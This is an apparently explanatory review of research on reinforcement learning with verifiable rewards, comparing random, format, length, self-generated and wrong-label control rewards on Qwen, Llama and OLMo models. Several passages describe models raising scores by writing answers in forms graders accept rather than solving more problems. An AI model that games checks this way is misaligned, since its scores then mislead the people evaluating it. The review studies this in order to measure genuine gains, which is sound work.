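# Format, reasoning-phrase and self-generated rewards as controls on the gains from verifiable rewards

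## Verifiable-reward training and what a control reward tests

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right attempts more probable. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models. DeepSeek then made the method popular with its model DeepSeek-R1, and most open reasoning models now depend on it, as Gupta and Joshi observe in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies.

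Scores on mathematics and code benchmarks usually rise under this training, but one experiment casts doubt on the natural explanation that the marks teach the model which reasoning works. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correctness check with a coin flip, and one model still gained 21.4 percentage points on a standard mathematics test, compared with 29.1 points with the real check. The coin flip is an example of a control reward, which replaces the correctness reward while everything else in the training stays the same. Comparing the two runs shows what the correctness signal adds.

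### The training loop

One step of RLVR on mathematics goes like this:

1. The trainer draws a batch of problems, each with a reference answer that the model never sees. The *Tulu 3* team used about 15,000 mathematics problems and as many instructions whose constraints a program can check.
2. The model samples several complete responses to each problem, working included. Each response is a rollout. Sampling involves chance, so the rollouts differ.
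3. A program extracts the final answer from each rollout, often from inside a `\boxed{}` expression, and compares it with the reference answer. For a programming task it runs the code against tests.
4. Each rollout gets a reward, normally 1 if the answer matches and 0 if it does not.
5. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens (word pieces) of the better-scoring rollouts become more probable and those of the others less probable.

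The loop then starts again with the changed model, often for several hundred steps.

In RLVR, the model gets one number per rollout, with no worked solution and no indication of which line went wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that if no rollout reaches the right answer, there is nothing to reinforce. RLVR reinforces what the model already produces at least some of the time, so researchers argue over whether it teaches new abilities or only elicits existing ones.

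The correctness reward also depends on how an answer is written. A checker that compares strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, and a correct answer in a form the checker cannot read earns 0. Gupta and Joshi cite one rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a common benchmark and accepted no wrong ones. A model can therefore raise its reward by writing answers in a form the checker accepts, without solving any new problems.

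### From rewards to updates

Most of the experiments on control rewards use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which the *Tulu 3* team used, trains a second network to predict how well a response will score and measures each response against that prediction. GRPO does without the second network and compares the rollouts for one problem with each other. Write $\mu$ for the mean reward in the group and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of those rewards. A rollout with reward $r$ then has the advantage

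$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Every token in the rollout gets this same advantage. A positive value makes the tokens more probable, a negative one less.

Take 8 rollouts, of which 3 are correct. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$. Each correct rollout gets $(1 - 0.375)/0.484 \approx +1.29$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.375)/0.484 \approx -0.77$. The three upward pushes and the five downward ones sum to zero. (These figures divide by the number of rollouts inside the standard deviation, the convention in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Software that divides by one fewer gives +1.21 and -0.72.)

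The model learns only from differences in reward within the group. If a format reward gives 1 for a boxed answer and all 8 rollouts box theirs, the mean is 1, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from that problem. The same happens with a correctness reward when all the rollouts are right or all are wrong, and the training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards such problems and samples others in their place. A format reward therefore stops changing the model once it boxes every answer, while a correctness reward continues to change it as long as it gets some problems right only some of the time.

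Just before that point, the format reward can still produce large advantages. With 7 boxed rollouts and 1 unboxed, each boxed rollout gets +0.38 and the unboxed one gets -2.65, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies rare outcomes. Liu and colleagues describe this as a bias toward problems that are very easy or very hard for the model, and their variant of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO, omits the division.

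GRPO also clips its updates, which matters for control rewards. The algorithm tracks the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the model sampled the rollout. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once this ratio passes an upper limit, typically 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once it falls below a lower limit, typically 0.8. Clipping is meant to keep training stable, but it treats probable and improbable tokens differently, and Shao and colleagues derive that it can give the update a direction even when the rewards carry no information.

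### Models, benchmarks and metrics

A base model has only been pretrained on large amounts of text, which teaches it to continue text. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions. To get answers from it, researchers usually put the question in a template, a fixed text that marks where the question ends and the answer should begin. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on example requests and good responses.

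Three model families recur in this literature: Qwen from Alibaba, Llama from Meta, and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data along with the models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. A common choice is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with seven billion parameters (the "7B" in its name) whose pretraining concentrated on mathematics.

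That model is an unusual starting point. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models answered every test question without a template, and they suspect that the pretraining text included questions joined to their answers. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark without a template, 50.6% with Qwen's own template and 0.0% with the template from DeepSeek's experiments. How to interpret a 20-point gain therefore depends on which of these scores it starts from.

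MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from the test portion of MATH, a dataset of competition-style problems. The AMC benchmark uses problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, a series of school contests, and AIME uses problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder round for students who do well in the AMC. A year of AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points, compared with 0.2 on MATH-500. Small gains on AIME are mostly noise unless researchers sample many answers per problem. AIME's advantage is that new problems appear every year, and those from 2025 are more recent than the training data of all the models that Shao and colleagues tested.

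The scores come in three versions. Pass@1 is the share of problems the model gets right with one answer. Some papers sample that answer. Others, such as *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), take the most probable token at each step so that the result is repeatable. Average@k is the mean accuracy over k sampled answers per problem, which estimates sampled pass@1 with less noise. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

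Pass@k can stay the same while the other two measures rise. On the problem above, with 3 correct rollouts out of 8, average@8 is 37.5% and pass@8 already counts the problem as solved. If training makes all 8 correct, average@8 rises to 100% but pass@8 stays the same. If training instead produces one correct rollout on a problem that had none, average@8 barely changes but pass@8 gains a problem. Comparing average@8 with pass@8 helps to distinguish a model that has become more reliable from one that can now solve more problems.

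### What each control keeps and removes

A benchmark score can rise after RLVR for at least four reasons. The usual explanation is that the correctness signal taught the model to reason better. Another possible explanation is that the model learned to finish its responses and put the answer where the checker can extract it, so solutions it was already finding are now marked correct.

Another possible explanation is sharpening, in which training moves probability toward outputs that were already likely. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes a right answer that starts among the model's 15 most probable guesses and becomes the top one. Finally, the update procedure itself, for instance through clipping, may improve the model whatever the rewards are.

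A single run with the correctness reward mixes all four. Shao and colleagues separated them by changing only the reward and keeping the model, training problems and other settings fixed.

Their random reward removes the most, because it depends on nothing in the rollout and leaves only the update procedure. When a model is usually right, most random rewards go to correct answers, but so do most penalties. If 6 of 8 rollouts are correct and 4 are chosen at random to be rewarded, then on average 3 of the rewarded rollouts and 3 of the penalized ones are correct, and their advantages cancel. As a check on the set-up, Shao and colleagues also set the probability of a reward to zero. All the rewards were then equal, and the model did not change, as the formula predicts.

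Even with this control, the effect of the update procedure is hard to tell apart from sharpening. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) found that clipping under uninformative rewards lowers the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible outputs. Lowering entropy is a form of sharpening, though the paper also found that it is not enough by itself to improve a model.

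A format reward encourages well-formatted answers, on top of any effect of the update procedure itself. Rewards that the model generates from its own majority answer or confidence deliberately sharpen its output distribution toward answers it already favors. An incorrect-label reward still requires a readable answer but rewards a wrong one. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) goes further with an inverted reward, which gives 1 to every wrong answer and 0 to every right one.

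| Control reward | What it depends on | How it can correlate with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A coin flip for each rollout | Only by chance |
| Format | Whether the answer has the required form, such as a filled `\boxed{}` | A response that reaches a readable answer is more often right than one that breaks off |
| Length | How long the response is | Responses that ramble or hit the length limit are often wrong |
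| Reasoning-phrase | Listed phrases or a style, such as the word "python" | Some styles go with higher accuracy in some models |
| Incorrect-label | A match with a wrong answer that the model often gives | Negatively, though the wrong answer may lie close to the right one |
| Inverted | Whether the answer is wrong | Negatively, by construction |
| Majority-vote | A match with the model's own most frequent answer | The most frequent answer is often the right one |
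| Self-certainty | How far the next-token probabilities lie from uniform | Models are often more confident when they are right |
| Low entropy | How narrowly the model spreads its probability | As for self-certainty |

If a format reward gains 15 points and the correctness reward gains 20, the correctness signal added 5 points beyond what format alone can do. The other 15 points did not necessarily come from format, since the correctness run may have improved in a different way. There is some evidence of such differences in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which often writes Python code in its working although it cannot run it. Shao and colleagues saw this habit increase under every reward they tried. It later declined under the correctness reward, as the model got better at reasoning in words, but stayed common under the format, random and incorrect-label rewards.

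The last three rows of the table need separate treatment because majority vote and confidence still carry some information about correctness, though they are weaker signals. In one majority-vote experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. This can happen because a wrong answer that differs from a wrong majority answer still gets the correct reward of 0. Suppose the right answer is 12, and 8 rollouts give 15 twice and six other wrong answers once each. The majority answer, 15, is wrong, but the six rollouts that gave other answers correctly get 0.

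The 92% somewhat overstates how well the method works, though. In this example, the two rollouts that answer 15 get an advantage of +1.73, so the update pushes the model toward a wrong answer. A correctness reward would have given all eight rollouts zero and left the model unchanged.

Whether a self-generated reward helps depends on the model's state before training. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue that confidence and majority-vote rewards both sharpen the model's initial distribution, which works when the model's confidence already correlates with correctness and fails badly when it doesn't. If a majority-vote reward nearly matches the correctness reward, that is therefore much weaker evidence that the gains don't depend on the correctness signal than if a random reward does. This makes random and format rewards more informative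 baselines, and both Shao and colleagues and Gupta and Joshi recommend that anyone proposing a new reward run them.

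## Five rewards compared on the same models

The advice to run random and format baselines is based mostly on one experiment. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five rewards, then repeated the comparison on nine other models. They published the paper in June 2025 and revised it in February 2026. The run with coin-flip rewards became the best known, but the other four runs on the same model help explain where the gains come from.

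### The five rewards

All the runs used GRPO on DeepScaleR, a public collection of mathematics problems with known answers. At each step the trainer took 64 problems and sampled 16 rollouts for each, then split the 1,024 rollouts into eight batches and updated the weights after each batch. Shao and colleagues left out the penalty that many GRPO set-ups include for moving too far from the starting model, because it would have complicated the comparison. One run took about a day on eight A100 GPUs, which is little computing for this kind of training.

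Each reward is either 1 or 0. The correctness reward is the usual one, and the random reward is a coin flip with a probability of 0.5. The other three work as follows:

- The majority-vote reward gives 1 when the answer matches a label that the model itself supplied. Before training, the model answered each problem 64 times, and its most common answer became the label for the whole run.
- The incorrect-label reward gives 1 when the answer matches a popular wrong answer. The labels again came from a vote, but the researchers kept only the problems on which the vote was wrong.
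- The format reward gives 1 to any response with at least one non-empty `\boxed{}` expression. Qwen2.5-Math's standard prompt already includes an instruction to box the answer.

This is a mild version of majority voting because the labels are fixed before training. Other methods recompute the majority answers as the model trains, so the labels can get worse along with the model.

The incorrect-label run also trained on a different selection of problems, those that the model usually got wrong. Its result therefore mixes the effect of wrong labels with the effect of harder problems, and there is no run with correct labels on the same selection to separate the two.

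### Gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B

Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 with its standard prompt. Every reward improved on that score.

| Reward | Accuracy at step 150 | Accuracy at step 300 | Total gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 78.2% | 78.5% | 29.1 |
| Majority-vote | 76.4% | 76.5% | 27.1 |
| Incorrect-label | 73.6% | 73.5% | 24.1 |
| Random | 65.0% | 70.8% | 21.4 |
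| Format | 71.4% | 63.2% | 13.8 |

The top three runs had levelled off by step 150. After that, the random run gained almost 6 more points, while the format run lost about 8. If training had stopped at step 150, the format reward would have looked clearly better than the random reward. The figures for step 300 are averages over neighboring steps, so small differences between the two columns mean little.

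An earlier set of figures puts format rewards ahead of random ones. In *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a May 2025 post in the Interconnects newsletter, co-author Nathan Lambert lists gains of 24.6 points for correctness, 19.8 for format and 15.8 for random rewards. It therefore seems unwise to read much into which of the two weakest controls did better.

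The 2.0-point gap between the correctness and majority-vote rewards is also weak evidence of a difference. On a test of 500 problems, a score in the high seventies has a standard error of about 1.9 points from the choice of problems alone. The 5.0-point gap between correctness and wrong labels is harder to dismiss, but it is still surprisingly small given that the wrong-label scheme never rewards a right answer.

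The results on AIME depend on the year of the test. On AIME 2024 the correctness reward raised the score by 15.3 points, compared with 10.3 for the format reward and 10.2 each for incorrect labels and random rewards. The test has 30 problems, so the correctness reward added about four and a half solved problems and the other three added about three each. On AIME 2025 the correctness reward had a clear lead, and the changes under the other four rewards ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5. Shao and colleagues consider differences below about 2 points on these tests to be possible noise, so the weakest of those four results are indistinguishable from no gain.

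The controls come close to the correctness reward on the older problems but fall behind on the 2025 problems, which are newer than the models' training data. Shao and colleagues suspect that the 2025 problems are further from what Qwen learned in pretraining, so a reward that only brings out existing knowledge helps less. Another explanation is that the older test problems leaked into the training data. The size of the difference is uncertain because there are only 30 new problems, but the difference is the best evidence in this experiment that checking the answers matters. The abstract of the revised version is accordingly blunter than the original, and states that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

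### Results on other models

The nine other models were the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, four Llama models and two OLMo2 models. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B all the rewards worked again, but the random reward took more than 100 steps to have an effect and raised the AMC score by only 4.9 points.

On the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 1.5 billion parameters, every reward except the random one clearly raised scores on MATH-500 and AMC, even the one based on incorrect labels. These two models had no extra pretraining on mathematics, so the effect is not confined to the specialized Qwen2.5-Math models.

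Outside the Qwen family, the control rewards mostly failed to raise accuracy. Both OLMo2 models improved substantially only with the correctness reward and stayed roughly flat or got worse with the format, random and incorrect-label rewards. The Llama models also gained little from these three controls, and some lost accuracy. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct benefited from the majority-vote reward as well as the correctness reward, which makes sense if its most common answers are right often enough to serve as labels.

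Shao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each model, so the settings may have suited Qwen better than the other models. Such details can matter a great deal. When they repeated an earlier method that trains on a single problem with its correct answer, Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% on MATH-500, while the model released by that method's inventors scored 71.2% in the same evaluation. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to their own changes to the set-up. A control's failure to improve one model is therefore weak evidence that it could never work on that model. But the correctness reward did raise the OLMo2 scores under the same settings, so the settings did not prevent those models from learning.

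The comparison also included three models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Two of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hardly improved with any reward, including correctness, probably because their earlier training had already used up the available gains. Comparing a control reward with the correctness reward is informative only on models that the correctness reward can still improve, so a tie on models like these is not evidence about the correctness signal.

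### Code reasoning

To explain why Qwen2.5-Math responds to almost any reward, Shao and colleagues looked at what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python that it cannot run, writes the output it predicts, and then gives its answer. Before training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 contained such code.

For instance, when asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a short program with the distance formula and predicted its output as 10.816653826391969, which is correct to every digit. It then worked out the exact form, $3\sqrt{13}$. Its predictions are sometimes wrong, though. When asked for 999 in base six, it wrote a correct conversion program but predicted the output 4323 instead of 4343.

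Small changes to the base-six problem suggest why the model writes code. With 1000 in place of 999, it wrote nearly the same program and got the right answer. When Shao and colleagues retold the original problem as a story about counting 999 objects with only the digits 0 to 5, the model solved it correctly in words, without code. The mathematics is the same in the original and the story, so the wording must trigger the code. They conjecture that during pretraining the model saw many code solutions to problems worded like those in the benchmarks.

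Whether code helps depends on the model:

| Model | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

In the two Qwen2.5-Math models, responses with code were right far more often than those without it. Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT (the instruction-tuned OLMo2) usually wrote code, but their responses with code were right less often than those without it. The other models wrote no code.

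These correlations don't show that code causes better answers, since a model might write code mainly for problems that it finds easy. Shao and colleagues therefore forced every response to begin with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 64.4%, a bigger gain than the format reward had left after 300 steps. The same sentence lowered Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2% and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. More code really does help the Qwen2.5-Math models, then, and it harms most of the others. (Direct rewards for the word "python", and bans on it, point largely the same way.)

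Code use in Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose to about 90% within 15 steps of training under every reward except the random one. Under the random reward it rose more slowly, eventually reaching 95.6%. Under the correctness reward it later fell.

### Which problems produced the gain

Shao and colleagues then sorted the 500 test problems by whether the model used code before training and whether it did at step 150. For each group, they counted how many more problems the model got right at step 150 than before training. Dividing that number by the net gain on the whole test gives the group's share of that gain.

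Averaged over the five rewards, the model gained 23.5 points, and 58.3% of that came from problems on which it switched from words to code. The average conceals large differences, which become clear when their percentages are converted back into numbers of problems:

| Reward | Responses with code at step 150 | Net problems gained | Words to code | Words both times | Code both times | Code to words |
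|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 47% | 144 | 36 | 62 | 14 | 32 |
| Majority-vote | 72% | 135 | 68 | 29 | 24 | 14 |
| Incorrect-label | 86% | 121 | 71 | 18 | 28 | 4 |
| Format | 93% | 110 | 83 | 8 | 21 | −2 |
| Random | 82% | 78 | 64 | 16 | −9 | 7 |

The switch to code accounts for 82% of the gain under the random reward and 75% under the format reward, but only 25% under the correctness reward. After training with the correctness reward, the model answered 94 of the 144 extra problems in words, compared with 6 of 110 with the format reward.

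By step 150, the model trained on correctness used code less often than before training. It answered 263 problems in words and got 82% of them right, compared with 74% of those it answered with code. The MATH-500 scores are fairly close, but the models improved in different ways. The format and random runs mostly made the model use code more often, whereas the correctness run made it much better at answering in words, which it had been bad at.

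This is good evidence that the correctness signal has some effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it doesn't prove that the model learned new reasoning. The groups depend on whether the model used code or words after training, and the problems it still answers in words may be ones that suit words. Some of the early failures in words may also have been responses that never reached an answer. The Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves more than the Llama and OLMo2 models do, and their responses with code often avoid this problem. When Shao and colleagues gave a reward of 0 to any response that repeated a string more than ten times and 1 to all others, the Qwen2.5-Math models improved and the other models mostly did not. Switching to code may therefore help partly because it lets the response reach an answer.

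Qwen2.5-7B showed the opposite pattern in the same analysis. Its average gain was 30.6 points, and 93.9% of that came from problems on which the model switched from code to natural language. The correctness, majority-vote and incorrect-label rewards all reduced its use of code. This may also explain why only the random reward didn't clearly help this model. If a random reward can only strengthen the most common behavior, it will strengthen a harmful one here, while the other rewards can favor responses that avoid it.

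Code reasoning does not explain all the gains, and Shao and colleagues present it as a case study. Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote code before training, yet it improved with every reward except the random one. It started at 3.0% on MATH-500, so it probably had a lot to gain just from giving readable answers.

### Why wrong labels can help

Rewarding wrong answers ought to make a model worse. Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why it didn't.

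One explanation for the gains from wrong labels is that many of those labels are nearly right. Suppose the label for the base-six problem were 4323, the model's own wrong answer. In a rollout that ends in 4323, the model has probably interpreted the question correctly, chosen repeated division and carried out most of the steps properly. All the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so rewarding the wrong answer also reinforces the correct work before it.

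The other reason is that a response earns the reward only if the checker can read its answer. A response that gets stuck repeating itself or never states a result cannot match any label, right or wrong. With the standard prompt, the evaluation could extract an answer from only 78.9% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500. A reward for matching a wrong label therefore works partly as a format reward. It is stricter than a reward for the box alone, because the response must also reach a plausible result.

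The choice of problems also limits the damage. The incorrect-label run used only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, so correct rollouts were in the minority from the start. The update therefore had fewer correct rollouts to penalize than it would have had on randomly selected problems.

In slides for a talk on the paper, the team adds another possibility, that a few of the wrong labels may be variants of the right answer that the answer extractor failed to recognize. A 2026 study by Zhu and Kang, described by Gupta and Joshi, suggests that this is a real problem. Zhu and Kang built wrong labels from a model's own mistakes and found that 16.4% of them were correct, because the reference answer was incomplete or the checker missed an equivalent form. Training on labels that were all wrong lowered the model's MATH-500 score by 9.0 points. For k above 1, its pass@k also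 fell below its level before training.

Those 9.0 points are nearly twice the 5.0-point gap that Shao and colleagues found, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments may differ in other ways. If a sixth of the labels in a set meant to be wrong can be right, some of the 24.1-point gain may have come from an unintended correctness signal. The incorrect-label result is therefore weaker evidence against the correctness signal than it first appears, and the random reward is the cleaner test.

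### The random reward

The gain from random rewards does not depend on the exact probability of a reward. Shao and colleagues also tried probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and each time Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 fluctuated for a while and then rose by 15 to 20 points. The probability mainly affected how long this took.

In the run with a reward probability of 0.001, the chance that at least one of a problem's 16 rollouts gets a reward is about 1.6%. If all 16 rewards are equal, the problem doesn't affect the update, so only about one of the 64 problems in each step changes the model. On that problem, one rollout, picked by chance, gets an advantage of +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26 each.

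The rewards and penalties for code cancel on average, just as they do for correct answers, so the presence of code in most responses does not explain the gain.

The gain from random rewards is less dependable than the gain from rewarding correctness. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model with random rewards on past AIME problems, which are harder than most of DeepScaleR, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues (2025) in which random rewards gave no consistent benefit and sometimes did harm. A single run with a random reward is therefore a poor baseline, and several runs with different random seeds give a much better idea of what the update procedure does when the reward carries no information.

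Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping in GRPO, because runs without clipping did not improve reliably. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They argue that the gain depends on how strong the model already is on the training problems, since a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs also gained from random rewards.

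## Rewards for answer format and length

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 13.8 points from a format reward. Much of that gain could come simply from putting right answers in the `\boxed{}` expression, where the grader (the program that scores a test) looks for them. But some responses have no box because they never reach an answer, and a model that learns to finish those responses has become more useful to a user.

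### The arithmetic of answer extraction

Suppose a model solves 70% of the problems on a test and boxes 65% of its answers, with right and wrong answers equally likely to be boxed. A grader that reads only boxed answers gives it a score of 0.70 × 0.65 = 45.5%. If training raises the boxing rate to 98% without changing which problems the model can solve, the score rises to 0.70 × 0.98 = 68.6%, a gain of 23.1 points.

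Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, write the score as a product:

$$\text{score} = q \times u$$

Here $q$ is the share of responses from which the grader can extract an answer, and $u$ is the share of those answers that are right. The example assumes that $u$ stays at 70% as $q$ rises, which need not be true. If every unboxed answer were right, the same model would start at 35%, and if the unboxed responses included all its wrong answers, it would start at 65%.

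Scoring the same responses twice can show what the unboxed responses contain. Chang and colleagues did this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They asked models to write the final answer after four hash signs and rewarded only right answers in that position. Their strict grader accepts only a number after the hash signs, while their lenient grader takes the last number in the response if there is none after the hash signs.

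Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score rose from 11.1% to 75.4% under the strict grader, but only from about 71% to 75.4% under the lenient one. About 60 of the 64 points therefore came from correct answers that the untrained model already gave, but in the wrong place.

The last number in a response isn't always the model's final answer, so two human annotators also judged a sample of the responses. By their labels, the gain was 2 to 5 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

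The effects of changing the set-up were consistent with most of the gain coming from format. When Chang and colleagues rewarded correct answers wherever they appeared, the average gain under strict grading over three runs fell from 62.7 points to 7.3. Rewording the prompt raised the untrained model's strict score to 54.4%. However, some improvement remained under lenient grading, where OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept a gain of about 4 points in each of three runs.

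Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 36.0% on MATH-500 but boxed an answer in only 60% of its responses. When they had a second language model judge the responses and ignore the box, the score was 35.8%, so the ordinary grader was missing hardly any right answers. If boxing were independent of being right, the second score would have been about 60%.

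Many of these responses contained no answer. Up to about 40% of this model's responses ended in repetition, compared with about 20% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues then trained the model with a reward of 1 for any final answer that the checker could read. This format reward raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.0 points, to 65.0%, while the correctness reward raised it by 37.6 points, to 73.6%. Over six benchmarks, the gains were 11.1 points with the format reward and 18.3 with the correctness reward.

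Both results are usually called format gains, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave few more right answers after training, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gave many more because more of its responses reached an answer. Both results are possible without the model having learned any new mathematics.

### Strict and lenient grading outside mathematics

The first kind of gain may be common when researchers test a model on subjects it was not trained on. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared released models that other teams had trained on mathematics with their base models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. For four pairs of 7B models, 82% of the gain measured by graders taken from public code disappeared under a grader that accepts an answer in the box or in the text.

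On one of these benchmarks, a set of school science questions called ARC-Challenge, the choice of grader could reverse the result. One Qwen2.5-7B model gained 30.6 points under two graders that read only the box. The same responses showed a gain of 1.0 point under a third grader, which also accepts letters in the text, and a loss of 1.8 points under a fourth, which looks for a line beginning with "Answer:".

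On MATH-500 and GSM8K, by contrast, Lyu found almost no format gain of this kind. Among responses with a readable answer, 96% to 97% had a box both before and after training. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that when these models' responses to mathematics problems lack a box, they mostly lack an answer too.

The 82% figure also does not hold for every larger model. For a 32B Qwen model trained with DAPO, the format share was only 2%, with a wide margin of error. Its base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked to.

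### Format alone against correctness

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, by a team from the Chinese company Baichuan and two universities, is the most extensive test of format as a training signal. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on either 17,000 problems from DeepScaleR or the 7,500 training problems of MATH. The format reward is 1 if the response has a box containing valid mathematics. A response with `\boxed{\frac{3}{2}}` gets the reward whether or not 3/2 is the correct answer, while an empty box or `\boxed{x +* 2}` gets nothing.

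For about 15 steps, the format run and the correctness run improved at the same rate. By then they had made over 85% of their total improvement. The format run barely improved over the rest of its 100 or so steps, as one would expect once nearly every rollout earns the reward.

The stall lowered the final score only slightly, however, at least in a run this short. Averaged over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the model's score rose from 36.6% to 51.6% with the format reward and to 53.0% with the correctness reward.

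Longer training can improve more than answer format. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) also graded responses both strictly and leniently. They found that a short run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct mostly taught the model to put its answer in the required tags. The share of responses with tags rose from 9% to 53%, while lenient accuracy changed much less. When they continued training for 2,000 steps past the apparent plateau, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. A comparison that stops after 100 steps may therefore miss much of what a correctness reward can add.

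The near-tie in the Baichuan experiment also depends on how the team generated the test answers. Its main results use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. In a separate comparison, it sampled the answers:

| MATH-500 accuracy | Before training | Format reward | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 50.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% |
| Sampled answers | 61.7% | 70.1% | 74.0% |

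Format accounts for 22.0 of the 22.2 points gained with greedy decoding, but 8.4 of 12.3, or about two thirds, with sampling. The base model scores 11 points higher with sampling, probably because greedy decoding makes it more likely to get stuck in a loop. Greedy decoding therefore leaves more for a format reward to fix.

The team also measured the share of sampled answers with a valid format, so the formula from the start of this section can separate the two effects. This assumes that the grader gave no credit to answers with an invalid format. Before training, 87.3% of answers had a valid format, and $u$ was 61.7/87.3, or 71%. The format reward raised the valid share to 96.3% but $u$ only to 73%. The correctness reward raised the valid share to 95.0% and $u$ to 78%. By this estimate, better formatting accounts for most of the gain from the format reward but less than half of the gain from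 the correctness reward.

### Adding a reward for length

To get past the stall, the team added a reward for the length of the response. Let $x$ be the length as a fraction of the maximum, and $p$ the fraction at which the reward is highest, normally 0.5. The length reward is

$$R_l = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & 0 \le x \le p \\[2ex] 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & p < x \le 1 \end{cases}$$

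A response with a valid format gets a reward of $1 + R_l$. Any other response gets $R_l$ if that is negative and 0 otherwise, so a good length cannot make up for a missing box. With $p = 0.5$, a valid response gets 1.75 at a quarter of the maximum length, 2 at half, 1.5 at three quarters and 0 at the full length. A response that reaches the maximum length without a valid box gets −1.

Length could partly predict correctness. A very short response may skip necessary steps, and a very long one is often repeating itself or about to be cut off. The length term also gives GRPO a training signal when every rollout contains a boxed answer, because the rollouts still differ in length and so in reward.

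The team tried the combined reward on six models. The scores are averages over the same three benchmarks, after training on DeepScaleR:

| Model | Before training | Format | Format and length | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 64.5 |
| OctoThinker-8B (Llama 3.1) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 38.7 |
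| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 13.1 |
| Mathstral-7B (Mistral) | 23.6 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 32.9 |

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* summarizes these results by dividing the final score under the combined reward by the final score under the correctness reward, which gives 92% to 107%. This ratio overstates the combined reward's effect, since the 72B model would get 87% without any training. Measured by gains over the untrained model, the combined reward achieves 78% of the correctness reward's gain for the 72B model, 85% for OctoThinker, 88% for Mathstral and over 100% for the other three. Format alone achieves only 59% of the correctness gain on OctoThinker and 44% on Mathstral, so its near-tie with correctness is partly specific to the Qwen models.

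All six models had also received extra training in mathematics before these experiments. The team expects limited gains from a base model that is not already strong at the task.

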